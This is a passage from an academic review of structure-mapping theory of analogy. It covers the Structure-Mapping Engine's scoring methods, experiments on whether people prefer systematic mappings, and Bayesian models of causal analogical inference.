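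SME gave the true analogy a score of 22.4 and the surface match 16.8, in line with people's ratings of how sound the comparisons were. It ranked the true analogy higher in four of the five triads. In the fifth, the intended analogy required a many-to-one pairing of objects, which structural consistency forbids. People had shown no clear preference in that triad either. Skorstad and colleagues acknowledge that SME's results depend heavily on how the descriptions are written. To limit this, they fixed their conventions in advance and told the people who encoded the stories nothing about the human ratings.

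A program with adjustable parameters can often reproduce a result if someone searches long enough for the right settings. Forbus and Gentner therefore measured how many settings worked, to see how much the result depended on the parameters. They varied three parameters: the local score for matched relations and attributes, the local score for matched functions such as PRESSURE and TEMPERATURE, and the multiplier. Seven values for each gave 7³ = 343 settings per method. In the main version, the local scores ranged from 0 to 0.9 and the multiplier from 0 to 16. A setting fitted the human judgements perfectly if the program ranked the true analogy above the surface match in all three triads.

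They also rewrote the descriptions to make three versions of the triads. In the first, abstract information dominated. In the second, the true analogy and the surface match produced equal numbers of match hypotheses. In the third, surface information dominated, and the surface match produced twice as many match hypotheses as the true analogy. The table gives the percentage of settings that fitted perfectly.

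| Scoring method | Mostly abstract | Balanced | Mostly surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trickle-down with capped addition | 75.8% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Trickle-down with the Dempster–Shafer rule | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Order-scoring | 69.1% | 47.2% | 0.0% |

The two-tank calculation above uses capped addition. Of the three methods, only this one fitted the judgements when surface information dominated, and it did so for 62 of the 343 settings.

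The original SME combined scores with the Dempster–Shafer rule, which comes from a formal theory of how to combine evidence. Under this rule, contributions x and y to the same match combine to 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Two contributions of 0.4 give 0.64 instead of 0.8, and each further contribution adds less. A match that already has a high score therefore gains little from the structure above it, whereas every additional surface match adds a new score. In the two-tank example, suppose each relation starts at 0.5 and passes on 80 per cent of its score, the share Falkenhainer and colleagues used. Map A then scores 3.51 and Map B 3.07, but a single extra isolated relation would raise Map B to 3.74.

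The low multiplier may also have contributed to this failure. The Dempster–Shafer rule requires a multiplier between 0 and 1, and capped addition also failed to fit all three versions whenever the multiplier was 1 or less. The study therefore does not separate the effect of the combining rule from that of the multiplier.

Capped addition fitted perfectly for all three versions at every sampled setting with a local score between 0.001 and 0.01 for relations and between 0.0001 and 0.01 for functions, and a multiplier between 4 and 16. The values in the two-tank example, 0.01 and 4, are at the edge of this range. Local scores of 0.3 or more for relations, or 0.9 or more for functions, failed, as did the low multipliers. Forbus and Gentner suggest that a low multiplier passes down too little to offset the many surface matches. A high local score starts every match close to the cap, leaving little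 room for structure to raise it.

The range is wide enough to show that the result did not depend on one lucky choice of numbers. However, the result covers only three triads, and the three versions retell the same stories with different amounts of detail.

### Why order-scoring failed

Order-scoring rewards higher-order relations directly instead of passing scores down. A match between statements of order n scores

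min(1, C × (1 + n × b)),

where C is the local score and b determines how much the order counts. With C at 0.01 and b at 4, GREATER and FLOW score 0.05 each and CAUSE scores 0.09. If the object pairs score nothing, Map A totals 0.19 and Map B totals 0.15. One more isolated relation gives Map B 0.20 and the lead.

Raising b does not solve the problem. CAUSE is a second-order relation, so it always scores less than twice as much as a first-order relation. Map A therefore scores less than four isolated first-order relations, whatever the value of b. Trickle-down, by contrast, applies its multiplier again at each level, so a large enough multiplier can offset any fixed number of isolated relations, provided the local score is small enough to keep the matches below the cap.

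Forbus and Gentner give a similar explanation, that the cap stops any single higher-order match from scoring very highly, whereas trickle-down also raises all the matches beneath it. They also object on theoretical grounds that order-scoring registers the presence of higher-order relations but only indirectly measures how well a system is connected. They suspect that every form of order-scoring would fail in the same way, although they tested only one. Their case against order-scoring depends on the Specificity Conjecture, because it did nearly as well as trickle-down on the mostly abstract descriptions and slightly better on the balanced ones.

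### Very deep structures

The cap limits how much depth trickle-down can detect. Suppose each relation below the top of a nested system has exactly one relation directly above it, every match has a local score of 0.01, and the multiplier is 4. From the top down, the first four matches score 0.01, 0.05, 0.21 and 0.85. The fifth would score 3.41, but the cap reduces it to 1. Every match below it also scores 1, however deep it is. Forbus and Gentner warned that for any setting there is a depth beyond which the method cannot detect more systematicity. They thought this depth might be too great to matter for human descriptions, or that people might have a similar limit and be unable to say which of two very intricate comparisons was sounder.

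Forbus and colleagues removed the limit from later versions of SME because many lower-level matches in large, deeply nested descriptions were reaching 1. SME now adjusts for scale only once it has a whole mapping. By default, version 4 gives each match, including object matches, a local score of 0.0005 and uses a multiplier of 8. With these values, Map B would need about nineteen isolated relations instead of eleven to win. If two matches above an object pair cannot belong to the same mapping, version 4 passes down only the higher of their scores.

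Another change reduces the number of irrelevant matches before scoring begins. Some relations, such as AND and the equals sign, occur so often that sharing one is weak evidence that two statements correspond. Researchers can label these relations ubiquitous, and SME then matches them only as parts of larger matching structures. Removing the labels increased the number of match hypotheses by an average of 183 per cent in a set of thermodynamics problems full of equations, but made no difference in a set of moral dilemmas.

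With current scoring, one system of relations in a comparison can get a far higher score than the others. In the version of the water and heat example in Gentner and Forbus (2025), the top kernel scores 0.98 and the other two score 0.02 and 0.0004.

### Fit to human judgements

Forbus and Gentner judged every setting and method by whether it reproduced people's rankings of the stories. They did not test whether the candidate inferences from high-scoring mappings were true. A setting that matched people's rankings perfectly would also reproduce any tendency people have to find false analogies convincing.

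Falkenhainer and colleagues describe SME's score as reflecting the aesthetics of a comparison rather than its validity or usefulness. They borrowed a formalism for evidence, but say their weights are unrelated to the probability of any statement about the base or target.

Forbus and Gentner wanted a structural score because someone who uses an analogy to discover something has to judge the comparison before knowing whether its implications are correct. The agent in the two-tank example is in that position, since none of its sensor readings shows whether the hot body or the cold one corresponds to tank u. It can still calculate that Map A scores 0.91 and Map B 0.27. It could conclude from the 1989 study that people would probably find Map A the sounder comparison, although rewriting the two models could reverse the scores. The study doesn't estimate how often the sounder comparison is correct.

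## Whether people prefer systematic mappings

The 1989 study compared SME's scores with people's rankings of a few stories. Other experiments tested people more directly, but a preference for systematicity can mean that people notice when matched relations form a connected system, that they choose between matches on that basis, or that they reach more accurate conclusions by doing so, which matters most for a tie-breaker.

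### Choosing between equally good matches

If Gentner's theory is right, people should give little weight to a good match that nothing connects to the rest of the analogy. Clement and Gentner (1989) tested this in *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping*, which a journal published in 1991. They invented creatures and machines so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. One base passage described the Tams, creatures that live on rock and grind minerals from it with their underbellies. It contained two causal facts:

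- A Tam uses up the minerals in one spot, so it stops using its underbelly until it finds another.
- A Tam's underbelly adapts to one kind of rock, so it cannot work on a different kind.

The target passage described robots that gather data from planets with probes. The robots sometimes stopped using their probes, and they could not use them on a new planet. Both effects matched effects in the base passage, but in each version of the target only one had a matching cause. In one version, the robots stopped because they had exhausted the data in one place, and they could not change planets because their delicate probes would not survive the flight. In the other, they stopped because their computers overheated, and they could not change planets because their probes had adapted to one planet. Because there were two versions, a preference for one effect in itself could not explain the results.

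The participants were 48 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. Half of them read four pairs of passages and rated how well each effect supported the analogy, on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the effect with a matching cause 6.28 and the other effect 4.89. When they had to choose between the two, they chose the effect with the matching cause in 76 of 96 cases. The other students read only the target passages and rated how important each effect was to the passage. Their average ratings were almost equal, at 5.22 and 5.31, so the preference came from the comparison.

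The students who saw both passages also explained their choices, which shows whether they noticed the structure. Of the explanations for the 76 choices that fitted the theory, 56 mentioned the similar cause and only 12 mentioned just the similar effects. Some students who picked the other effect also cited a similar cause, often one they had made up. For example, they said the robots were specialised for one planet when this was not in their version of the passage.

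This experiment shows that people choose by shared causal structure, but the choice was narrower than the one in the two-tank example. Before the students judged the effects, they had already matched the objects, such as Tams with robots and underbellies with probes, and both effects fit those matches. They were deciding which facts belonged in an analogy, whereas choosing between Map A and Map B means deciding which objects correspond.

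The preferred effect also had more matching material around it, because its cause matched too. Map A and Map B, by contrast, preserve equal numbers of statements. Clement and Gentner doubt that an unrelated match next to the effect would have had the same influence, but they did not test this. They also left open whether people would respond the same way to facts that regularly occur together without one causing the other.

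### Which inferences people draw

In a second experiment, Clement and Gentner removed both effects from the target passages and asked 16 students to predict one new thing about the target from the analogy. The effect with a matching cause made up 53 per cent of the predictions and the other effect 12 per cent. Among 16 students who read only the target passages, each effect made up 12 per cent. In a later task, students chose between the two predictions, and the two groups differed significantly on only two of the four analogies.

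A third experiment, with 48 students, used three analogies, and the students who saw both passages had to memorise the base first. The effect with a matching cause again made up 53 per cent of their predictions, and the other effect made up 22 per cent. For one analogy they showed no preference, with 37.5 per cent for each effect. When tested on that analogy's base passage, 42 per cent of them had made an error, almost always about a cause. Among the 14 who made no errors, 50 per cent of predictions were the effect with a matching cause and 28 per cent were the other. Clement and Gentner conclude that the students who made errors had misremembered or misunderstood the causes. They advise caution because leaving those students out meant that the two versions of the target passages were no longer fully balanced.

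In their tables, "correct" means only that the theory predicts the answer. Tams and their robot counterparts do not exist, so a prediction about them cannot turn out to be true or false.

*Constraints on Analogical Inference* (Markman, 1997) extended this work to analogies in which one thing could correspond to several others. Participants from the Columbia University community took the role of a college dean who moves to a new university. They read descriptions of departments at the old university that gave causes and their effects, such as excellent teaching that led to oversubscribed courses. The descriptions of the new university gave only causes, and participants predicted what might happen there. In the last of the four experiments, they could not look back at the descriptions of the old university. The table gives the average number of inferences of each kind per question.

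| Experiment | Participants analysed | Effects of the matching cause | Other facts from the old university | Ideas found in neither description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 60 | 1.26 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 47 | 1.45 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 3a | 78 | 1.41 | 0.36 | 1.02 |

In the first experiment, each question had one connected effect and five unconnected ones that participants could have copied. Random copying would have favoured the unconnected effects by five to one, but participants inferred the connected effect more than twice as often as all the others combined. In one of the four conditions of Experiment 3a, however, the difference between connected and unconnected facts was not reliable, and Markman had no explanation for this.

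In two studies, Smith and Gentner (2010, *Structural Constraints and Real-World Plausibility in Analogical Inference*) found that people relied substantially on structure but were also influenced by how plausible an inference was. Markman describes experiments by Keane (1996) that kept the structure the same and varied only how easy it was to adapt a solution to the new problem. People were more likely to infer the solutions that were easier to adapt.

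Systematicity also affects which of two things people prefer to use as the base. Bowdle and Gentner (1997), in *Informativity and Asymmetry in Comparisons*, gave 48 Northwestern University undergraduates 18 pairs of short stories and asked which direction of comparison they preferred for each pair. In one story, a monk named Peter spills his food, is dismayed because he considers waste a sin, and fasts for a week. In a less coherent version, a monk named Luke spills his food and fasts without that reason. Other versions gave an irrelevant reason for the dismay or shuffled the events. Participants clearly preferred to say that the less coherent story was like the more coherent one, which makes the more coherent story the base.

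Five further experiments supported the explanation that a more connected base has more to add to the target. The preference followed the coherence of the items rather than how many features only one of them had. People were also more likely to draw inferences in the preferred direction and rated comparisons in that direction as more informative. Mo and Gentner (2024) returned to this preference in *Exploring Analogical Asymmetry*. The 1997 experiments show that people notice connectedness and use it to choose the direction of a comparison. They do not test a choice between mappings, because Peter corresponds to Luke in either direction. Also, drawing more inferences does not mean that more of them are true.

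### When an object has several possible partners

Markman's materials came closer to a choice between mappings. Suppose the English department at the old university resembles the computer science department at the new one because both win research grants, and the new music department because both have excellent teachers. At the old university, the grants led the English faculty to hire research assistants. Someone who mixed the two correspondences might predict that computer science would win grants and music would therefore hire the assistants. No participant in the four experiments made such a mixed inference. People noticed that a department could correspond to several others, but they kept the mapping one-to-one within each inference.

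Gentner cites a 2004 study by Krawczyk and colleagues as evidence that people implicitly aim for structurally consistent mappings, and Smith and Gentner cite a 2005 study by Krawczyk and colleagues as evidence for one-to-one mapping in particular. But one-to-one mapping can't be used to choose between Map A and Map B in the two-tank example, because both satisfy it.

In Markman's second experiment, several consistent mappings were available. The new music department shared two facts with the old English department and one each with anthropology and political science. When asked which departments corresponded to music, 47 of the 60 participants named English, 25 named anthropology and 17 named political science. Across the experiment, participants made about as many inferences from departments that shared one fact (an average of 0.62 per question) as from departments that shared two (0.64).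 If they had reasoned only from the best overall mapping, most of their inferences should have come from the departments that shared two facts.

The participants seem to have kept using several mappings, each internally consistent. This is sensible for a dean who wants to anticipate every possible problem, but a tie-breaker has to select one mapping and reject the rest. The task may have encouraged participants to keep several mappings, since each question concerned a single fact and they could reread the descriptions. Even so, the experiment gives no sign that people abandon the alternatives when one mapping fits better overall.

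In an experiment by Markman and Gentner (1993), which Bowdle and Gentner describe, people saw pairs of pictures in which objects that looked alike had different roles. When asked which object in one picture best matched an object in the other, they generally chose the one that looked similar. They chose the object with the same role more often if they had first rated how similar the two pictures were. The choice was between appearance and role, so the experiment does not show how people choose when both pairings preserve relations but only one set of relations is connected.

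### Whether systematic structure makes people more accurate

Testing accuracy requires a task with a right answer, and Gentner and Toupin (1985) gave children one in *Systematicity and Surface Similarity in the Development of Analogy*. The 72 children came from schools and preschools in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half were eight to ten years old. The younger half were four to six according to the report's method section, but five to seven according to the abstract of the journal version, Gentner and Toupin (1986).

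Each child heard nine short stories and acted them out with toys. In one, a cat goes on a trip and returns to find its friend the walrus playing with a seagull. The angry cat jumps into the seagull's wagon, which rolls down a hill until the seagull stops it. Half the children heard systematic versions, which made the causes explicit. In their version of this story, the cat was jealous and had told the walrus not to play with anyone else, and a moral at the end explained that jealousy had got the cat into trouble. The other children heard the same events, but were told that the cat was strong and heard no moral.

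Once a child could act out the story correctly, the experimenter introduced three new animals, read out which role each one had, and asked the child to act it out again. Some sets of new animals looked like the originals in the same roles, and some looked like none of the originals. In the hardest set, the new animals looked like originals in different roles, so a seal might take the cat's role even though it looked more like the walrus.

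Misleading resemblances made both age groups less accurate. The systematic versions helped the older children significantly, but only when the resemblances were misleading. The younger children did not benefit significantly. However, Gentner and Toupin acknowledge in a footnote that the effect of systematicity did not differ significantly between the age groups. The younger children may therefore have benefited too, but by too little for the experiment to detect.

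Children who heard either version were almost perfect when the new animals looked like the old ones, so better memory for systematic stories does not seem to explain the result. Some older children also corrected themselves halfway through a scene. One began with the wrong character, then remembered that it was the greedy one who got stuck in the well from eating too much.

Adults show a similar benefit. In *Transfer of Training as Analogical Mapping*, Schumacher and Gentner (1988) taught people to operate a simulated device, then asked them to transfer the procedure to another. Clement and Gentner report that people who had learned a systematic model of the first device needed substantially fewer trials to perform accurately, even though the procedures were the same.

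These two studies are the best evidence here that systematic structure improves accuracy, but in both, the researchers had built the second story or device to match the first, so a faithful copy of the base was the right answer. The results show that connected knowledge helps people carry out a mapping and catch mistakes in it, but not that the most systematic mapping is usually correct when nobody knows which mapping is correct.

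### Recall and judged soundness

People use different kinds of similarity to remember an earlier case and to judge it. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) measured both in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*. In the first experiment, 30 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read 32 stories, including the one about Karla the hawk. About a week later, they read 18 new stories and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. They then rated the soundness of each pair of stories, meaning how well someone could draw conclusions about one from the other.

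| New story | What it shared with the original | Originals recalled | Soundness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface match | events and similar characters | 78% | 2.80 |
| Analogy | events and causal or plot structure | 44% | 4.40 |
| Events only | events | 25% | 2.74 |

The analogy and the events-only story in each set had the same characters, which were unlike those in the original, so the large difference in their soundness ratings came from the causal or plot structure. Surface matches were by far the best at reminding students of the original stories, but students rated them hardly any sounder than events-only stories.

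Gentner and colleagues worried that the instructions had revealed the expected answer to the students by describing unsound matches as superficial. In the second experiment, they removed that description and collected ratings from people who had not done the memory task. Soundness ratings still depended mainly on shared relations, and recall mainly on surface similarity. In a fourth experiment, people could use relational structure to recognise the right story among alternatives, so they had not simply failed to store that structure.

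These experiments show that people notice shared structure when both stories are in front of them and rate such pairs as sounder. But the ratings are opinions about which inferences would hold, so they don't show whether those inferences are correct. Gentner and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Reed (1987), whose participants sometimes rated a mathematical problem with a similar story as more useful than one with the same solution structure. They suggest the participants may have lacked the mathematical knowledge to recognise or apply the better analogy.

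The gap between recall and judgement matters in practice because people often fail to think of an analogy they could use. Gick and Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumour with radiation when a beam strong enough to do so would also harm the surrounding flesh. The solution is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. About 10 per cent of people find it unaided, about 30 per cent found it after reading a story about soldiers who converge on a fort, and about 75 per cent found it after a hint that the story might be relevant.

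Researchers still dispute how large the gap is outside the laboratory. Holyoak and Koh (1987) found that surface and structural similarity affected recall about equally, while only structural similarity affected how well people applied what they recalled. Other critics objected that memorising stories for an experiment is artificial, and Blanchette and Dunbar (2000) found that people produced many more analogies when they were trying to persuade someone. But people might invent those analogies rather than remember them, so Trench and Minervino (2015) used popular films that participants had already seen. Gentner reports that 70 per cent of participants used the relevant film in a persuasive argument when the new situation resembled it on the surface, and 30 per cent when it did not. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) likewise conclude in *Reviving inert knowledge* that surface similarity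 prompts most reminders of earlier situations.

The gap matters less for an agent that changes its world model, because the agent has both the old and new models available and has to align them. Its task is more like rating a pair of stories than trying to remember a story from last week.

### How far the stories generalise

Clement and Gentner used four pairs of passages in each of their first two experiments and three in the last. Adding participants makes the estimates for those passages more precise, but does little to show whether the results hold for other passages. Gentner and colleagues criticized much of the earlier research for the same reason, since it often used between one and four stories. Their own first experiment used 18 sets of stories, and the difference in soundness held when they treated the stories rather than the students as the sample. The soundness result is therefore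 more general than the results about choosing matches and inferences.

The materials are also unusually tidy. Researchers who already had the theory in mind wrote short texts with a few clear causes and made sure that the competing facts were equally easy to match. Experimental control requires such texts, but they leave out most of the surface detail that Forbus and Gentner expected to outweigh structure in real descriptions. The preference for systematic matches may be weaker where people must first work out which facts are causes, as with the memorised passage that many students misunderstood.

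Most of the participants were students at American universities, and Gentner was an author of most of the studies. Markman's experiments are a useful replication of the work on inferences, though he had also published with Gentner. There is little evidence from other populations. Ntim (2013), at the Catholic University of Ghana, used the same types of match in *Differential Effects of Analogy Types on Retrievability and Inferential Induction*. He reported evidence that analogy works differently when it reminds people of earlier material than when it helps them understand new material. This supports the distinction between recall and inference, but the study does not compare how strongly people in different cultures prefer systematicity.

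Ichien et al. (2023) found that people give relations more weight when they judge how similar things are than when they judge how different they are. If that weight depends on how a question is worded, no single experiment can establish how strongly people prefer relations in general.

People in these experiments may also have been looking for shared causes rather than connected structure. Systematicity is supposed to depend only on how statements connect, whatever their subject, but the connections in Clement and Gentner's passages and in Markman's were all causal, so either preference would have produced the same answers. Gentner reports that the same mapping process appears to operate in perceptual and mathematical comparisons, which don't involve causes. Lee and Holyoak (2008) argue that causal analogies need a separate process, and their experiments with causes that prevent an effect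 can separate the closeness of a match from the strength of an inference.

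## When a good match supports an inference

An agent has reason to rely on systematicity only if systematic mappings tend to lead to true conclusions, regardless of what people prefer. Gentner's theory describes how people interpret analogies, but it can also be read as advice about which conclusions to accept. On that reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the theory implies that an inference is more plausible when the mapping behind it is more systematic. Psychologists have tested whether people are more confident in such inferences, and philosophers have asked whether that confidence would be justified.

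### Replacing CAUSE with AND

One objection concerns the meaning of higher-order relations. Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010), in *Analogical and Category-Based Inference*, present a version that the psychologist Lance Rips published in 1990. Suppose someone describes the solar system with the statement

CAUSE{AND[MORE-MASSIVE-THAN(sun, planet), ATTRACTS(sun, planet)], REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)}.

Replacing CAUSE with a second AND leaves the form of the statement unchanged, so a rule that considers only syntax treats the two versions alike. In the two-tank example, the same replacement would leave Map A's score at 0.91. But the version with AND gives much less reason to expect an electron to revolve around a nucleus, because AND means only that all three facts hold in the solar system. CAUSE means that the planet revolves because of the sun's greater mass and attraction, so a similar difference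 in mass and a similar attraction in the atom are reasons to expect a similar motion.

Myers and Gentner (2017), in *Analogical Inferences in Causal Systems*, reply that structure-mapping theory distinguishes relations that constrain the statements they link, such as CAUSE and PREVENT, from relations that do not, such as AND. They say that only constraining relations make a mapping systematic. Recent versions of SME let a researcher make a similar distinction by labeling AND as ubiquitous. The distinction answers Rips's example, but it weakens Gentner's original claim that the rules use only syntax, because someone has to know what AND means before deciding that it should not count.

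Few experiments can separate the meaning of CAUSE from the structure it creates. Holyoak and colleagues cite Lassaline (1996) as an exception, for finding that a causal relation supports an inference more strongly than a non-causal relation of the same form. A structural score that weights all relations equally cannot reproduce this difference. Colhoun and Gentner (2009), in *Inference processes in causal analogies*, report that Lassaline also found that people judged an effect more likely in the target when the target shared the property that caused it in the base, and that additional causal links of this kind strengthened the inference.

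### Preventive causes

Causes that prevent an effect allow a sharper test, because sharing such a cause makes two things more alike but should make the effect less likely.

Lee and Holyoak (2008) based an experiment on this conflict. In an example that Myers and Gentner reproduce, an imaginary Animal A has blocked oil glands, along with flaky skin, muscular forearms and a weak immune system. The skin and the forearms are generative causes, which means each tends to produce blocked glands. The weak immune system is a preventive cause, which tends to prevent them. Participants then read about Animal B, which had either all three of these properties or only two, but they were not told what the properties did in Animal B. They rated either how similar the animals were or how likely Animal B was to have blocked glands.

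Animal B seemed most similar to Animal A when it shared all three properties, but most likely to have blocked glands when it lacked the preventive one. Colhoun and Gentner repeated the experiment with 70 students at Northwestern University; 36 rated similarity and 34 rated likelihood. Holyoak and colleagues used a similar design in which gene mutations caused or prevented a skin condition. They asked 20 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, how many out of 100 such animals would have the condition.

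| Causes present in the target | Similarity (Colhoun and Gentner) | Likelihood of the effect (Colhoun and Gentner) | Likelihood of the effect (Holyoak and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two generative, one preventive | 7.53 | 74.4 | 73.6 |
| Two generative | 6.35 | 89.4 | 95.2 |
| One generative, one preventive | 5.01 | 46.1 | 28.5 |

Removing the preventive cause lowered similarity by more than a point and raised the likelihood of the effect by 15 points in one study and almost 22 in the other. Removing a generative cause lowered both similarity and likelihood. A measure that simply rises with the amount of matching material cannot produce this pattern.

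The experiment tests similarity more directly than systematicity. Colhoun and Gentner point out that the descriptions of the targets contained no relations, so the animals shared only properties. Nobody varied how well connected the shared relations were. However, Lee and Holyoak also ran an experiment in which the causes were relations and the analogy linked two different domains, and people's predictions again depended on what the causes did.

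The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a scientific example of the same conflict. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so by analogy simple life might exist on Mars. The analogy matches present-day Mars more closely than ancient Mars, because Mars is frozen now and was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Systematicity would therefore favour life on Mars today, but freezing temperatures make life less likely, which is a reason to favour ancient Mars instead.

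### A Bayesian model of causal analogies

Holyoak and colleagues explain these judgements with a model that has four steps:

1. Learn which causes operate in the base and how strong they are.
2. Match the causes in the base to those in the target.
3. Carry the causal links and their strengths over to the target.
4. Use the resulting causal model of the target to calculate how probable the effect is.

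The strength of a generative cause is the probability that it produces the effect when it is present, and the strength of a preventive cause is the probability that it blocks the effect. With two generative causes of strengths g₁ and g₂ and a preventive cause of strength p, the probability of the effect is

P(E) = [1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)] × (1 − p).

The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one generative cause works, and 1 − p is the probability that the preventive cause fails to stop it. If every strength is 0.5, the effect has a probability of 0.375. Without the preventive cause, the probability doubles to 0.75.

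People reading about an imaginary animal do not know the strengths. The model therefore starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally probable and revises these probabilities after learning whether the effect occurred in the base. This revision is what makes the model Bayesian. If w stands for one possible set of strengths, the prediction for the target is the average

P(E in target) = Σ P(E | w, causes in target) × P(w | outcome in base), summed over all w.

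The average becomes an integral when strengths can take any value between 0 and 1. The table compares the results of this calculation with people's average ratings in the gene-mutation experiment, in which another 20 students learned that the effect had not occurred in the base. The full model also includes a background cause that is always present, but the calculation here omits it to keep the arithmetic simple.

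| Causes present in the target | Effect occurred in base: calculated | Effect occurred in base: people | Effect did not occur in base: calculated | Effect did not occur in base: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two generative, one preventive | 54 | 73.6 | 27 | 19.2 |
| Two generative | 81 | 95.2 | 71 | 92.1 |
| One generative, one preventive | 37 | 28.5 | 18 | 17.8 |

When the effect fails to occur in the base despite two generative causes, the preventive cause is probably strong. So people's rating for the target with all three causes fell from 73.6 to 19.2, although the target matched the base equally well in both conditions. The simplified calculation correctly predicts the order of the ratings but not their sizes. Holyoak and colleagues likewise judged their full model mainly by the pattern of its predictions. With no parameters adjusted to fit the data, those predictions correlated at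 0.93 with people's average ratings in this experiment and the next.

In the next experiment, 20 students learned that the target had the effect and judged how likely it was that an unobserved generative cause was present and had produced it. Their average rating was 74.4 when the target had the other generative cause and the preventive cause, but 45.4 when it had only the generative one. Removing the preventive cause now lowered confidence, because the known generative cause could then explain the effect by itself. When the preventive cause is present, a second generative cause becomes more likely. The same shared property therefore weakens one inference and strengthens another, so no single score for the whole mapping can measure support for both.

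This reversal was less clear when Holyoak and colleagues used an analogy between liquids that solidify when mixed and stars that fuse. Across the 31 students analysed, the average ratings did not differ reliably. When the researchers grouped the students by their patterns of answers, 17 followed the earlier pattern and 14 showed roughly the opposite one. Some students in the second group seem to have treated the unobserved cause as an effect of the others. Because the researchers formed the groups after seeing the answers, the split is more useful as a suggestion about how people reason than as a test of the model.

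In the Bayesian account, people can still use a good structural match to choose a causal model. Lee and Holyoak (2010), in *Causal Models Interact with Structure Mapping to Guide Analogical Inference*, taught 45 students about two types of an imaginary liver disease in rats. In both types, a hormone and an enzyme tended to cause the disease. In type A, the enzyme triggered an antibody that blocked the enzyme's effect. In type B, the hormone triggered an antibody that blocked the hormone's effect. The students then estimated how likely human patients were to have each type.

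| Description of the patient | Antibody present | Antibody absent |
|---|---|---|
| Substances named as belonging to type A or B | 73.6 | 92.4 |
| Substances called only "a hormone", "an enzyme" and so on | 67.2 | 41.3 |

The figures are average ratings for the type that fitted the patient. When the names made the type obvious, the antibody lowered confidence in the disease, as expected of a preventive cause. Without the names, it raised confidence, because the substance that triggered it showed which type of rat disease to compare with the patient. In that condition, 33 of the 45 students identified the matches that the structure supported.

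The model accounts for uncertainty about the match by averaging the predictions from the possible bases, weighting each by the probability that its base is the right one. In the condition without names or an antibody, nothing distinguished the two types, so each had a weight of one half. The causal part of the model does not supply these weights. Holyoak and colleagues do not offer a theory of mapping, and they chose materials for which existing programs such as SME would find the intended correspondences. Their results show how to reason once the probabilities of the matches are known, but not what probability to assign to a more systematic match.

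### Separating the analogy from the causal reasoning

Colhoun and Gentner accept that removing a preventive cause raises confidence in the effect, but they do not think this refutes structure-mapping theory. An analogy between two animals supports many inferences besides the one about the effect, for example that flaky skin tends to produce blocked glands in Animal B. They argue that the strength of the analogy should depend on all of these inferences.

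To test this, they gave 22 students lists of possible inferences and asked which were probably true. Students accepted 81 per cent of the inferences when the target shared all three causes, 54 per cent when it shared the two generative causes, and 41 per cent when it shared one generative and one preventive cause. These percentages follow the same order as the similarity ratings. For inferences about the effect alone, students accepted 65, 86 and 18 per cent respectively, which repeated the earlier conflict.

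The list was longer when the target had only two causes, because it also included the missing property, which almost nobody inferred. Without that item the averages are 81, 67 and 50 per cent, so its inclusion does not explain the order. A more serious problem is that the average depends heavily on how many properties the animals share. When an animal was not described as having the preventive property, people accepted in only 12 per cent of answers that the property works against the effect in that animal. Each shared property therefore adds support for an inference about that property. Someone who needs to know whether Animal B has blocked glands is not helped by learning that the comparison supports many other conclusions.

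Colhoun and Gentner's proposal about how people reach the conclusion is more persuasive than their measure of overall strength. They suggest that people get a causal model of the target from the analogy and then evaluate it with ordinary causal reasoning. If so, people should give the same answer whether they learn the causal relations from the base or from the description of the target.

In their second study, four groups of 9 to 11 students judged targets with different combinations of causes. One group saw no base, and the others saw a base with different amounts of information. For a target with one generative and one preventive cause, the three groups that had not learned whether the effect occurred in the base gave average ratings between 36 and 43, regardless of where they had read the causal relations. The group that learned the effect had occurred in the base gave an average rating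 of 65.8. The groups were small, so the similar ratings from the first three are weak evidence that they reasoned the same way. Still, both this similarity and the fourth group's higher rating fit the Bayesian model, whose predictions correlated at 0.92 with the results.

Colhoun and Gentner also showed that a program could split the task in this way. SME first produced the candidate inferences, each with a score for how well the mapping supported it. A separate calculation then divided the support for generative relations by the support for all causal relations. If every relation has equal support, the result is 2/3 for the target with all three causes, 1 for the target with only the generative causes, and 1/2 for the target with one of each. People's ratings for these three targets in the same study were 74.4, 89.4 and 46.1.

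This ratio is too simple to be a general account because it leaves out whether the effect occurred in the base. In the gene-mutation experiment, that fact changed the rating for the target with all three causes by more than 54 points. Colhoun and Gentner say a more complex calculation could use this information, and they present the ratio only to show that causal reasoning can follow the analogy as a separate process.

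Myers and Gentner examined more closely what people carry over from the base. Each student read about two bases. In one, an animal had the effect despite having one generative cause and two preventive causes, so people could conclude that the generative cause outweighs both preventive causes. In the other, an animal had the effect with two generative causes and one preventive cause, which does not show that either generative cause alone outweighs the preventive one. The 32 students analysed gave a target with one generative and one preventive cause from the base an average rating of 62.28 when the base had two preventive causes and 47.28 when it had two generative causes. Similarity ratings did not differ significantly.

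In a further experiment, the same students read about a base with one generative and two preventive causes, then judged two targets that both had the generative cause. They judged the effect more likely when the target's preventive cause came from the base (62.31) than when it was new (48.59). Myers and Gentner conclude that people carried over the relation between the causes, namely that one was stronger than the others, rather than a fixed strength for the generative cause.

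These experiments count against the two probability calculations that Myers and Gentner considered, but not against the Bayesian model. That model revises its estimate of every cause, so it also infers that the preventive causes in the base are probably weak. The simplified calculation gives 44 against 37 for the first experiment and 44 against 33 for the second. With the background cause added, the results are 54 against 52 and 54 against 41, which are still in the observed order. The predicted difference in the first experiment is then much smaller than the one Myers and Gentner found, but their results do not require a separate relation of relative strength.

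The two sides disagree about whether a theory of analogy should include causal reasoning. They agree that aligning the base with the target provides causal relations, and that people judge how likely the effect is by considering what those causes do. On either account, a high structural score can be a reason to consider a causal model of the target even if that model implies that the effect is unlikely.

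### Whether the match is relevant to the conclusion

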